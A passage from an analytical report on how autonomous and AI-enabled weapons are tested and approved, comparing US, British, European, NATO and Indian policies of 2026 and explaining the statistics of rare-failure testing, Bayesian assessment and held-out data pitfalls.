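The manual requires testers to test a model inside the complete system, although testing the model by itself is optional. Testers have to deploy the trained model in an environment that may combine live and simulated equipment, on the hardware and software planned for operations, or in another operational setting. They also evaluate the consequences of its errors, and they must consider the effects of compression. Engineers often shrink a model to run on a small computer aboard a drone, and the smaller model may make different mistakes.

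Evaluators also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, even outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. For the counter-drone gun, this would measure how often the operator's confirmation catches a mistake, which hazard tables do not show. Live-fire testing, which traditionally examines how weapons damage targets and survive hits, must now include attempts to deceive the model or poison its data.

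All this work continues after delivery, and the master plan has to identify the measures that testers will check again as sensors, data and threats change. DOT&E must approve any departure from the manual's procedures by programmes on its oversight list. The manual does not name anyone to approve exceptions for other programmes.

### The push for speed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy that set a 30-day target for adopting new commercial models and created a board to waive testing requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth also told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints. The board cannot waive tests required by statute, such as the initial operational test of a major programme,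 but it may be able to waive the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, which are department policy.

The rule on lawful use led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A supplier's terms are a poor substitute for test evidence, but Anthropic's had limited the use of generative models in weapons while the department had no operational test procedures written for them.

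*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy", which slowed the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors, while rivals fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also presents AI as a way to protect American troops and to harm fewer civilians through more precise operations. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not identify them.

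The memorandum requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for national security AI. All AI agencies adopt must be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness to include maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this definition requires more than testers could show for a learned model, because nobody can list all the conditions a system was not designed for.

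Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected a week later in a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, and that a single incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded American system. Gallego also doubted that anyone had analysed these risks well enough before setting a 90-day deadline. He asked Hegseth six questions, including what would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory.

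Both sides say they want rigorous testing, and they disagree mainly about how much harm delay causes. The administration's concern about delay is reasonable when soldiers are dying for lack of a working counter-drone gun. But the memorandum doesn't estimate the harm testing delays have caused, so readers can't use it to tell wasteful checks from useful ones. Moving faster is a weaker answer to Gallego's argument about manipulation, because finding out how an enemy might deceive a model takes time and skilled testers.

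The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text is the latest public version and any changes to testing or review are unknown. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it, though that would break with past practice.

Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS would treat a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. That could extend coverage to targeting software such as Maven, which the 2023 text covers only if it counts as part of a weapon system.

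Meanwhile, other orders are changing the approval process. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that aims to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's planners are to discuss acquisition powers for it with Congress by the end of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command with those powers would both promote and buy autonomous weapons, which would make independent testing more important.

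### What Congress may put into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change it without Congress. As Liang reports, the draft also clarified "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

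The committee supported autonomous weapons in general and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would have DOT&E ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's much looser version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues.

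On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House and Senate bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that the House released a version the same day and that some differences remained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on an alternative testing route for some programmes, regional test hubs and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. Judging by their section headings, the bill's titles on procurement and on research and testing do not include the Senate's rules on human judgement or its incident repository. If those rules have survived, they are in a later part of the bill.

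### The British approach

The United Kingdom's main policy is *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across British defence, not only in weapons, and puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

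Project teams rate the ethical risk of their AI, which is broader than the accident risk that safety engineers grade. A table links the risk that remains after the team has put controls in place to the level of approval the project needs, which can be as high as a minister. Kinetic uses, those that apply physical force, get special attention. Teams can also tailor the requirements to the project, so a logistics planning system would not be expected to need as much documentation as a gun.

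Who must approve a system depends on the kind of weapon and who selects the targets under the American directive, but on how much risk remains under the British policy, JSP 936. The American directive does not cover the planner or the unarmed mine-hunting vehicle, but JSP 936 does. A supervised counter-drone gun is exempt from senior review in the United States but could need a British minister's approval if its remaining risk were high enough.

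The British method seems better suited to proportionate scrutiny, because harm does not depend on whether a system fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. But it is also easier to manipulate. A team that wants quick approval has an incentive to overrate its controls, because a lower rating for the remaining risk lets a less senior person approve the system. The American test of whether a human selects each target is cruder, but an outsider can check it more easily.

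The 2024 document is Part 1 of JSP 936 and contains the mandatory rules. Publications in this series normally put advice on following the rules in a Part 2. Tailoring depends heavily on such advice, because without it two teams with similar systems could reach quite different conclusions about how much evidence to collect.

### Europe, NATO and India

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to risk, and "high-risk" uses carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. It exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so if a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the police version can still come under the Act.

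EU member states set their own rules for military AI. In 2025 the European Defence Agency, which helps them cooperate on equipment, published a white paper called *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, which includes a use case on certification. Such an example can help national authorities agree on what evidence to ask for, but the white paper has no legal force, and each authority still decides what to accept.

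NATO has a similar problem coordinating its 32 members. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The alliance then created a Data and AI Review Board, which in 2023 began work on a certification standard to help members and industry check new AI projects against the principles. A revised strategy in 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI. Shared test sites could spare small countries the cost of building their own, and common methods would let members use each other's results, though each member still decides for itself which weapons to accept.

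In October 2024, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, launched the *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* framework and guidelines for the country's armed forces. The framework is based on reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and it gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system against these principles. They overlap heavily with the principles of NATO and the United Kingdom. Such principles are fairly easy to agree on, but they do not specify how many trials a gun needs or who must approve it.

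### What each policy scales

The American and British documents are detailed enough to compare directly:

| Policy | What increases with risk | Highest approval it requires | How benefit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The standard of testing; some autonomous weapons also need senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Through exemptions, urgent waivers and the definition of failure |
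| Manual 5000.101 | The scope of operational testing | None of its own | Testers measure how well the system performs its mission |
| JSP 936 | The level of approval, with requirements tailored to the project | Ministers | Outside the table, which starts from the remaining risk |

The directive comes closest to weighing benefit in its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the definition rules out minimising risk by never engaging targets. It therefore accepts some errors for the sake of military effect. The exemptions for defensive weapons apply a similar trade-off in advance to a whole class of systems, presumably because people under attack stand to gain so much from a fast response.

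Neither American document requires a written comparison of the expected benefit with the remaining risk. An official deciding whether to approve the counter-drone gun would receive test results on how many drones it hits and an analysis of how it might hit a friendly aircraft. The official would still have to judge how many lives the gun is likely to save at a particular base, and how large a risk to friendly aircraft that would justify.

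## How much testing can prove: the statistics of rare failure

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "sufficient confidence", which statistics can translate into a number of trials if failures are not too rare. A trial is one run with a clear outcome, such as an engagement in which the counter-drone gun either works or fails.

### Counting trials without failure

Suppose the gun fails in a fraction p of its engagements. It gets through one engagement with probability 1 − p, and through n independent engagements with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that the failure rate is below p choose a number of trials that a gun with failure rate p would be unlikely to survive:

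(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% requires 299 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99ⁿ first drops below 0.05 when n is 299. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials required is about 3 divided by p, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials, n, by more than half. A gun with failure rate p can then pass with either no failures or exactly one, so the condition for confidence C becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C.

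| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 473 when they see one failure, a gun that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can now pass at either point.

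The zero-failure test can also reject good systems. A gun that fails once in 1,000 engagements is ten times better than the 1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The 95% confidence means that a gun at the limit would pass at most one time in twenty, not that a gun that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough.

About 3,000 engagements without a failure could support a rating of Remote (below 1 in 1,000) on the American safety standard's example scale, but running them would be very expensive. A rating of Improbable (below 1 in a million) would require three million such engagements, more than any test range could stage.

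### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that testers draw them from the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same throughout.

Trials are often not independent because they share the same conditions. Suppose a test team runs 300 engagements over ten days, and each day's light and haze largely decide whether the recognition model works. In the extreme case, the team has only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analysed a similar case for a monitor that decides when a self-driving car must intervene. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic answer. When they allowed for some doubt about independence,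 the confidence they could guarantee rose over the first failure-free trials but eventually fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures might only reflect a long spell of easy conditions.

The reliability of any software depends on the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the same product can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. The problem is worse for a learned model because its developers can't say in advance which differences between environments will affect its reliability.

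A failure rate measured in trials may be accurate for random attacks but won't hold once an opponent finds a weakness. If one approach path in 1,000 confuses an anti-drone gun, the gun will fail against 0.1% of drones arriving on random paths. An opponent who discovers that path will use it every time, and nearly every drone will then get through.

Someone must also decide whether each trial was a failure, which is hard when the system or its operator intervenes. If an operator stops the gun from firing at a helicopter, testers have to work out from the recordings whether it would have fired. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with automatic braking, where a safe stop does not show that the car needed to brake.

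### Failure rates too low to test

Two 1993 papers argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

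Finding and fixing faults takes too long to solve this problem. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, analyzed data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened its average time to failure less than fourfold, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones.

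They also show that if observers start with no opinion about a program and watch it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run another t hours without failure is only one in two. A thousand hours without failure is therefore poor evidence that a program will run for a million.

Adding a second, separate system may reduce the risk of failure less than engineers often hope. If two recognition models each miss a friendly aircraft once in 1,000 times, both will miss it once in a million times only if their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. Two models trained on the same images would probably share even more of their mistakes,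 and measuring how often they fail together takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of a very reliable single system.

The argument concerns extreme requirements, which many military systems do not have. Littlewood and Strigini observed that armed forces often set lower safety requirements than civil users do, because they accept more risk from faults in exchange for protection from the enemy. Ordinary trials can easily test whether a mine-hunting vehicle finds nine mines in ten. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software. What testing can show depends on the system, the claim and the money available.

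### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian statistics lets assessors count evidence from outside the trials. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the trials, and update it with the results. But when the trials produce few or no failures, the prior largely determines the answer, and assessors can seldom justify a complete distribution.

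Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below a design goal ε. The method then considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p, where p is above ε, is at least about

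θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose engineers designed the gun to fail once in 1,000 engagements, and the buyer wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the gun meets its design goal, 83 trials without a failure are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, 569 are needed. The classical formula requires 299 in either case. For self-driving cars that must match human drivers' rate of fatal accidents, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million or 476 million miles without a death are needed, depending on the assessor's initial confidence, compared with 275 million under the classical formula.

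The reduction in testing is justified only if the 90% figure is well founded. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the gun, this could be a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing into an air corridor. A contractor's assurance that the neural network performed well in the laboratory is much weaker support. No number of failure-free trials can justify claiming a failure rate below the design goal, because the assessor offered no evidence about lower rates.

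Once failures have occurred, the conservative method requires more testing than the classical one. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion. Salako and Muhammad add that the records must show which kind of failure occurred. If a log for the gun counts "errors" without separating missed drones from shots at friendly aircraft, it can make confidence look easy to regain after a failure. In one of their cases, an assessor who knew the type of failure could not regain confidence however long the system then ran without failing.

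Researchers working for the Pentagon's DOT&E have developed Bayesian ways to combine contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulation and operational results, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). Pooling could spare armed forces many expensive trials. But an early laboratory result and a late field trial may concern different versions of a model in different conditions, and giving them equal weight would bring back the errors described above.

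### Making failures happen more often

Littlewood and Strigini thought stress testing could help find bugs in software but doubted that it could measure reliability. Engineers test a bridge by loading it beyond anything it will carry, but a program, they argued, has no single scale of stress and can fail on an ordinary combination of inputs.

A newer kind of stress test uses a learning algorithm to search a simulation for failures. Engineers applied it to ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm controls the random numbers behind the simulated sensors, pilots and aircraft. It searches for a near mid-air collision, in which two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and earns a higher score for a more probable sequence of events. Designers can then fix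 the most likely accidents first. The test does not measure how often accidents happen, which supports Littlewood and Strigini's view that such tests are mainly for finding faults.

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate. Suppose a friendly helicopter crosses the gun's field of fire in one engagement in 10,000. Engineers can put a helicopter in half of their simulated engagements, 5,000 times as often as in reality, and then count each resulting failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the gun fires at the helicopter in 1% of these cases, 20,000 runs produce about 100 failures and an estimated rate of one failure per million engagements. Plain simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce as many failures.

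The calculation depends on knowing where the failures are. If the gun also fires at gliders and nobody thought to include gliders, the estimate leaves those failures out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, warns that estimates can collapse when the sampling gives too little weight to part of the failure region. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) reports that such methods are severely inefficient in complex traffic, which has limited many of them to short scenes with few moving objects.

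Simulations also have to resemble the real world. Simulations of TCAS, an older collision-avoidance system, suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots respond. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) stresses that such results require an accurate model of how aircraft behave near each other. Airline pilots try to avoid collisions and their habits change slowly, but drone attackers change their tactics when they learn what the gun does, so a model of their behaviour can be out of date before testing ends.

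Faster testing helps most with systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their one-in-a-billion requirement, but a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years. The logistics planner is closer to the second case, because it makes few decisions and a computer can replay them quickly. Judging its answers remains difficult. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the rule that labels each result right or wrong.

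### Covering many conditions with few runs

The zero-failure formula gives an average over the conditions of use. Commanders also want to know when a system is likely to fail, but the gun's conditions can combine in almost ten million ways. Showing a failure rate below 5% in each of the 25 combinations of light and range alone would take 1,475 trials without a failure, or 59 per combination.

A designed experiment yields more information per run by changing several conditions at once in a balanced pattern. If half of 32 runs take place at night, half in rain and half at long range, with every pairing equally common, testers can compare the 16 night runs with the 16 day runs, then regroup the same 32 runs to compare weather and range. Changing one condition at a time would take many more runs for the same precision. The method works best for measurements such as the distance at which the gun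 first detects a drone, since a pass or fail result carries less information.

Combinatorial coverage, the method of trying every pair or triple of settings at least once, is easiest to see with three conditions of two settings each. There are eight combinations, and these four trials include every pair:

| Trial | Light | Weather | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Quadcopter |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Fixed-wing |
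| 3 | Night | Clear | Fixed-wing |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Quadcopter |

The gun's ten conditions have five settings each, which makes 1,125 pairs of settings from different conditions. One trial covers 45 of these pairs, so 25 trials could be enough in theory, though practical plans need somewhat more. Covering all 15,000 triples takes at least 125 trials.

Such a plan is good at exposing faults that depend on two settings and appear every time those settings are combined. But the four trials never include a fixed-wing drone at night in rain, so they would miss a fault that needs all three conditions. Each pair also occurs only once, so if the gun misses quadcopters in the rain 20% of the time, it has an 80% chance of passing that trial.

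For a learned model, the list of test conditions may be incomplete. Testers list light, rain and range because those matter to people, but the model may be reacting to something nobody listed, such as the texture of the clouds behind the drone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that opaque software or AI components have unknown performance in scenarios that testers have not tried. That warning still applies after testers have covered every condition on the list.

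Testers also cannot put the results of a designed set of trials straight into the zero-failure formula. If half the trials take place in rain and half under clear sky, the combined results are of little direct use for estimating the failure rate at a desert base where it rains one day in fifty. Testers have to estimate a failure rate for each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs in use. Many programmes therefore need both a designed set of trials to find weak spots and a random sample from realistic conditions to estimate the overall rate.

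### False alarms when targets are rare

A detector can look far better in a test than at sea even if its error rates never change. Suppose the mine-hunting vehicle flags 95% of the mines it scans (its recall) and 1% of the harmless objects (its false-alarm rate). Its operators care about precision, the share of flagged objects that are mines.

| | Test set | Real seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
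| Mines among them | 50,000 | 100 |
| Mines flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

Test sets often contain many targets because testers need enough of them to measure recall. On a seabed where one object in a thousand is a mine, the same vehicle raises more than ten false alarms for every mine it detects. A diver or a second vehicle has to spend time checking each one, and a crew that has checked ten rocks in a row may check the eleventh object less carefully.

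To reach 90% precision on this seabed, the vehicle would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 9,500 harmless objects. By the zero-failure formula, testers would need to test it on roughly 28,000 such objects without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low. Recordings of real seabed can supply that many objects much more cheaply than staged trials.

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, does not show this problem. It combines recall and false-alarm rates across all possible alarm thresholds, and neither rate depends on how common targets are. Salako and Muhammad note that the score can mislead when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Liu and Feng say that in safety-critical perception for self-driving cars the imbalance often exceeds a million to one. A buyer should therefore ask for precision at the expected number of targets, or for the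 two error rates needed to calculate it. The precision figure for the gun would differ between a quiet month and a mass attack, even with the same software.

### What an update does to earlier trials

If engineers retrain the gun's model every month and the buyer wants 299 clean trials of each version, they need 3,588 clean trials a year. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much it reduces reliability. The old results may therefore not hold even after a small update, though people are tempted to assume they do.

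Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version needs when the assessor has evidence from the old version and some confidence that the new one is no worse. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, the assessor needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessment of the old version started with 90% confidence that it had met its design goal, while the assessment of the new one starts with only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse.

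Putting the gun's numbers into their formula gives a similar result. After 83 clean trials of the old model, the new one needs 24 more if confidence that the update did no damage is 99%, and 218 if it is 80%. The amount of retesting therefore depends largely on how well engineers can show that the update did no damage. One inexpensive check is to run both versions on the same recorded scenes and examine every case where they disagree. The National Academies want evaluators to test each retrained model on earlier conditions as well as newly observed ones. Some live trials are still necessary because recordings cannot show how an opponent would have reacted to the new version's behaviour.

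Moving a system to a new place raises the same question, even if its software is unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) objects to the usual choice between reusing all the old evidence and discarding it. In its example, a car had driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without failure and was about to operate in summer, with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. The winter record replaced about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter driving added less and less. For a gun moved from a desert to a coast, it might be much harder to justify the belief that the new place is no worse.

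Commercial language models can change even when the armed force has not retrained them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the model's weights, system prompt, filters, searchable documents and request routing as parts of the tested configuration. A supplier may change several of these within hours. For each reliability claim, the paper recommends stating the version, the conditions of use and the changes that require a new assessment. It also recommends light monitoring between full tests.

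Designers can keep some test evidence valid after an update by separating the parts that change from the parts that guarantee safety. Trials of the gun's mechanical stop remain valid when engineers retrain the recognition model, as long as the stop works the same way whatever the model does. Those trials cover only the air corridor that the stop protects. Elsewhere, a friendly helicopter's safety still depends on the new model, and the evidence for it is limited to the trials that model has been through.

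## What tests on held-out data show

Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training and reserve for testing. A computer can run a recognition model over thousands of recorded images in an afternoon, while a test range might host a few dozen engagements a week. The value of a held-out test depends on how closely the recordings resemble what the system will encounter in use, and on whether developers actually kept them out of training.

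### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems distinguishes four sets:

| Set | Purpose | Source of the data | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Developers compare versions and adjust settings | Same population as the training set | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model | Often the same population again | Yes |
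| Independent test | Testers estimate performance in operations | Realistic scenarios, including examples unlike the training data | No |

The validation set has little to do with validation in the procurement sense.

The independent set stays secret because a developer who could test on it repeatedly might pick a model that scored well by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 90% of images right in the long run, and tests them all on the same 400 images. Chance moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400)). If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly 93% on average. The developer picks that version and honestly reports 93%, but it will average 90% on new images.

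No example in the independent set may appear in any of the others. This rule does not exclude near-copies. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a study of radar images, points out that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates, so a random split puts near-copies on both sides of the split. Consecutive video frames cause the same problem. Testers can avoid it by assigning all the data from a given flight, site or vehicle to a single set.

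The manual says the independent set is expected to grow over time. It probably has to, because the set becomes less secret each time testers tell a developer which images the model got wrong.

The manual also suggests two measures of whether the test data are adequate. The first is how similar they are to the training data, since a test set that closely matches the training set shows little about how the system performs in new conditions. The second is whether combinations of features that occur in operations also occur in the test data. For the counter-drone gun, testers could list the pairs of conditions they expect at a base, such as rain with a fixed-wing drone, and count how many appear in at least one recording. The manual sets no pass mark for either measure.

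Careful preparation can make a dataset too easy. Developers commonly remove outliers, correct labels and fill in missing values. An outlier may be a sensor fault, but it may also be the only picture of a drone in a snowstorm. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers recommends that testers know about each of these steps.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose testers run the gun's model on recordings of 970 hostile drones and 30 friendly aircraft. A confusion matrix sets the true labels against the model's:

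| | Model's label: drone | Model's label: friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drone | 965 | 5 |
| Friendly aircraft | 12 | 18 |

The model labels 12 of the 30 friendly aircraft, or 40%, as drones. Its overall scores are still high because 970 of the 1,000 objects in the test are drones. Its accuracy is 98.3% (983 of the 1,000 objects), its precision is 98.8% (965 of the 977 objects it labelled as drones), and its recall is 99.5% (965 of the 970 drones). A program that labelled everything a drone would be 97% accurate.

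Testers therefore need the error rate for each class and enough examples of the rare class. Even if the model had labelled all 30 friendly aircraft correctly, the zero-failure formula would show with 95% confidence only that it mistakes fewer than about 9.5% of friendly aircraft for drones.

In the guidebook's more extreme example, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless. The guidebook also warns against relying on the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall that gives them equal weight. Here the F1 score would be 99.1%.

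Developers can make the model more cautious by raising the score an object must reach before the model labels it a drone. Suppose the model then mislabels one friendly aircraft instead of 12, but misses 70 drones instead of five. Accuracy falls to 92.9%, although friendly pilots are much safer. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the damage a missed drone would do, which commanders can judge better than developers.

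Armed forces can make this choice by accident if they write a contract badly. In another of the guidebook's examples, a contractor is rewarded for detecting chemical attacks. It therefore trains the detector with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, which can produce so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. Testers should find out which measure the developer was trying to maximise.

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives labels with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct. Testers usually sort results into bands of similar confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of results in its band, to get the calibration error. If a model gives 600 labels at 95% confidence and gets 90% right, and 400 at 70% confidence and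 gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points. Calibration matters if operators use the model's confidence to decide which labels to check.

Some researchers call a model robust if small changes to its input barely change its output, and others if its worst performance is still acceptable. Testers can measure the first kind of robustness by altering images slightly and comparing the results. The second is harder to measure because a learned model can fail suddenly between two conditions in which it works well. The designed experiments described earlier assume that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. The guidebook warns that they therefore tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are. It recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately.

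### When the scene changes

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. An operator who checked only the low-confidence labels would probably have missed most of the errors.

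Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which mattered most. The figures come from Simpson's remarks, not from a published test report.

Shaya's 2026 experiments separate some of these causes. The first used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow border of ground, and trained and tested the network again. It still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this because the patterns in the ground differed from vehicle to vehicle, a flaw in MSTAR that researchers reported as early as 2004.

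Shaya repeated the experiment with ATRNet-STAR, a newer set covering 40 civilian vehicle types. The networks trained on images from simple scenes of sandstone and bare soil. Shaya tested them on held-out images from those scenes and on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes:

| What the network could see | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
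| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The network was 97% accurate on held-out images from familiar scenes, and a buyer who saw only that result would have expected the same accuracy elsewhere. In new scenes the background misled the network, and accuracy rose by eight points when Shaya removed the background. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not help SARATR-X, which relied on the background even more and scored 16.8% in the new scenes.

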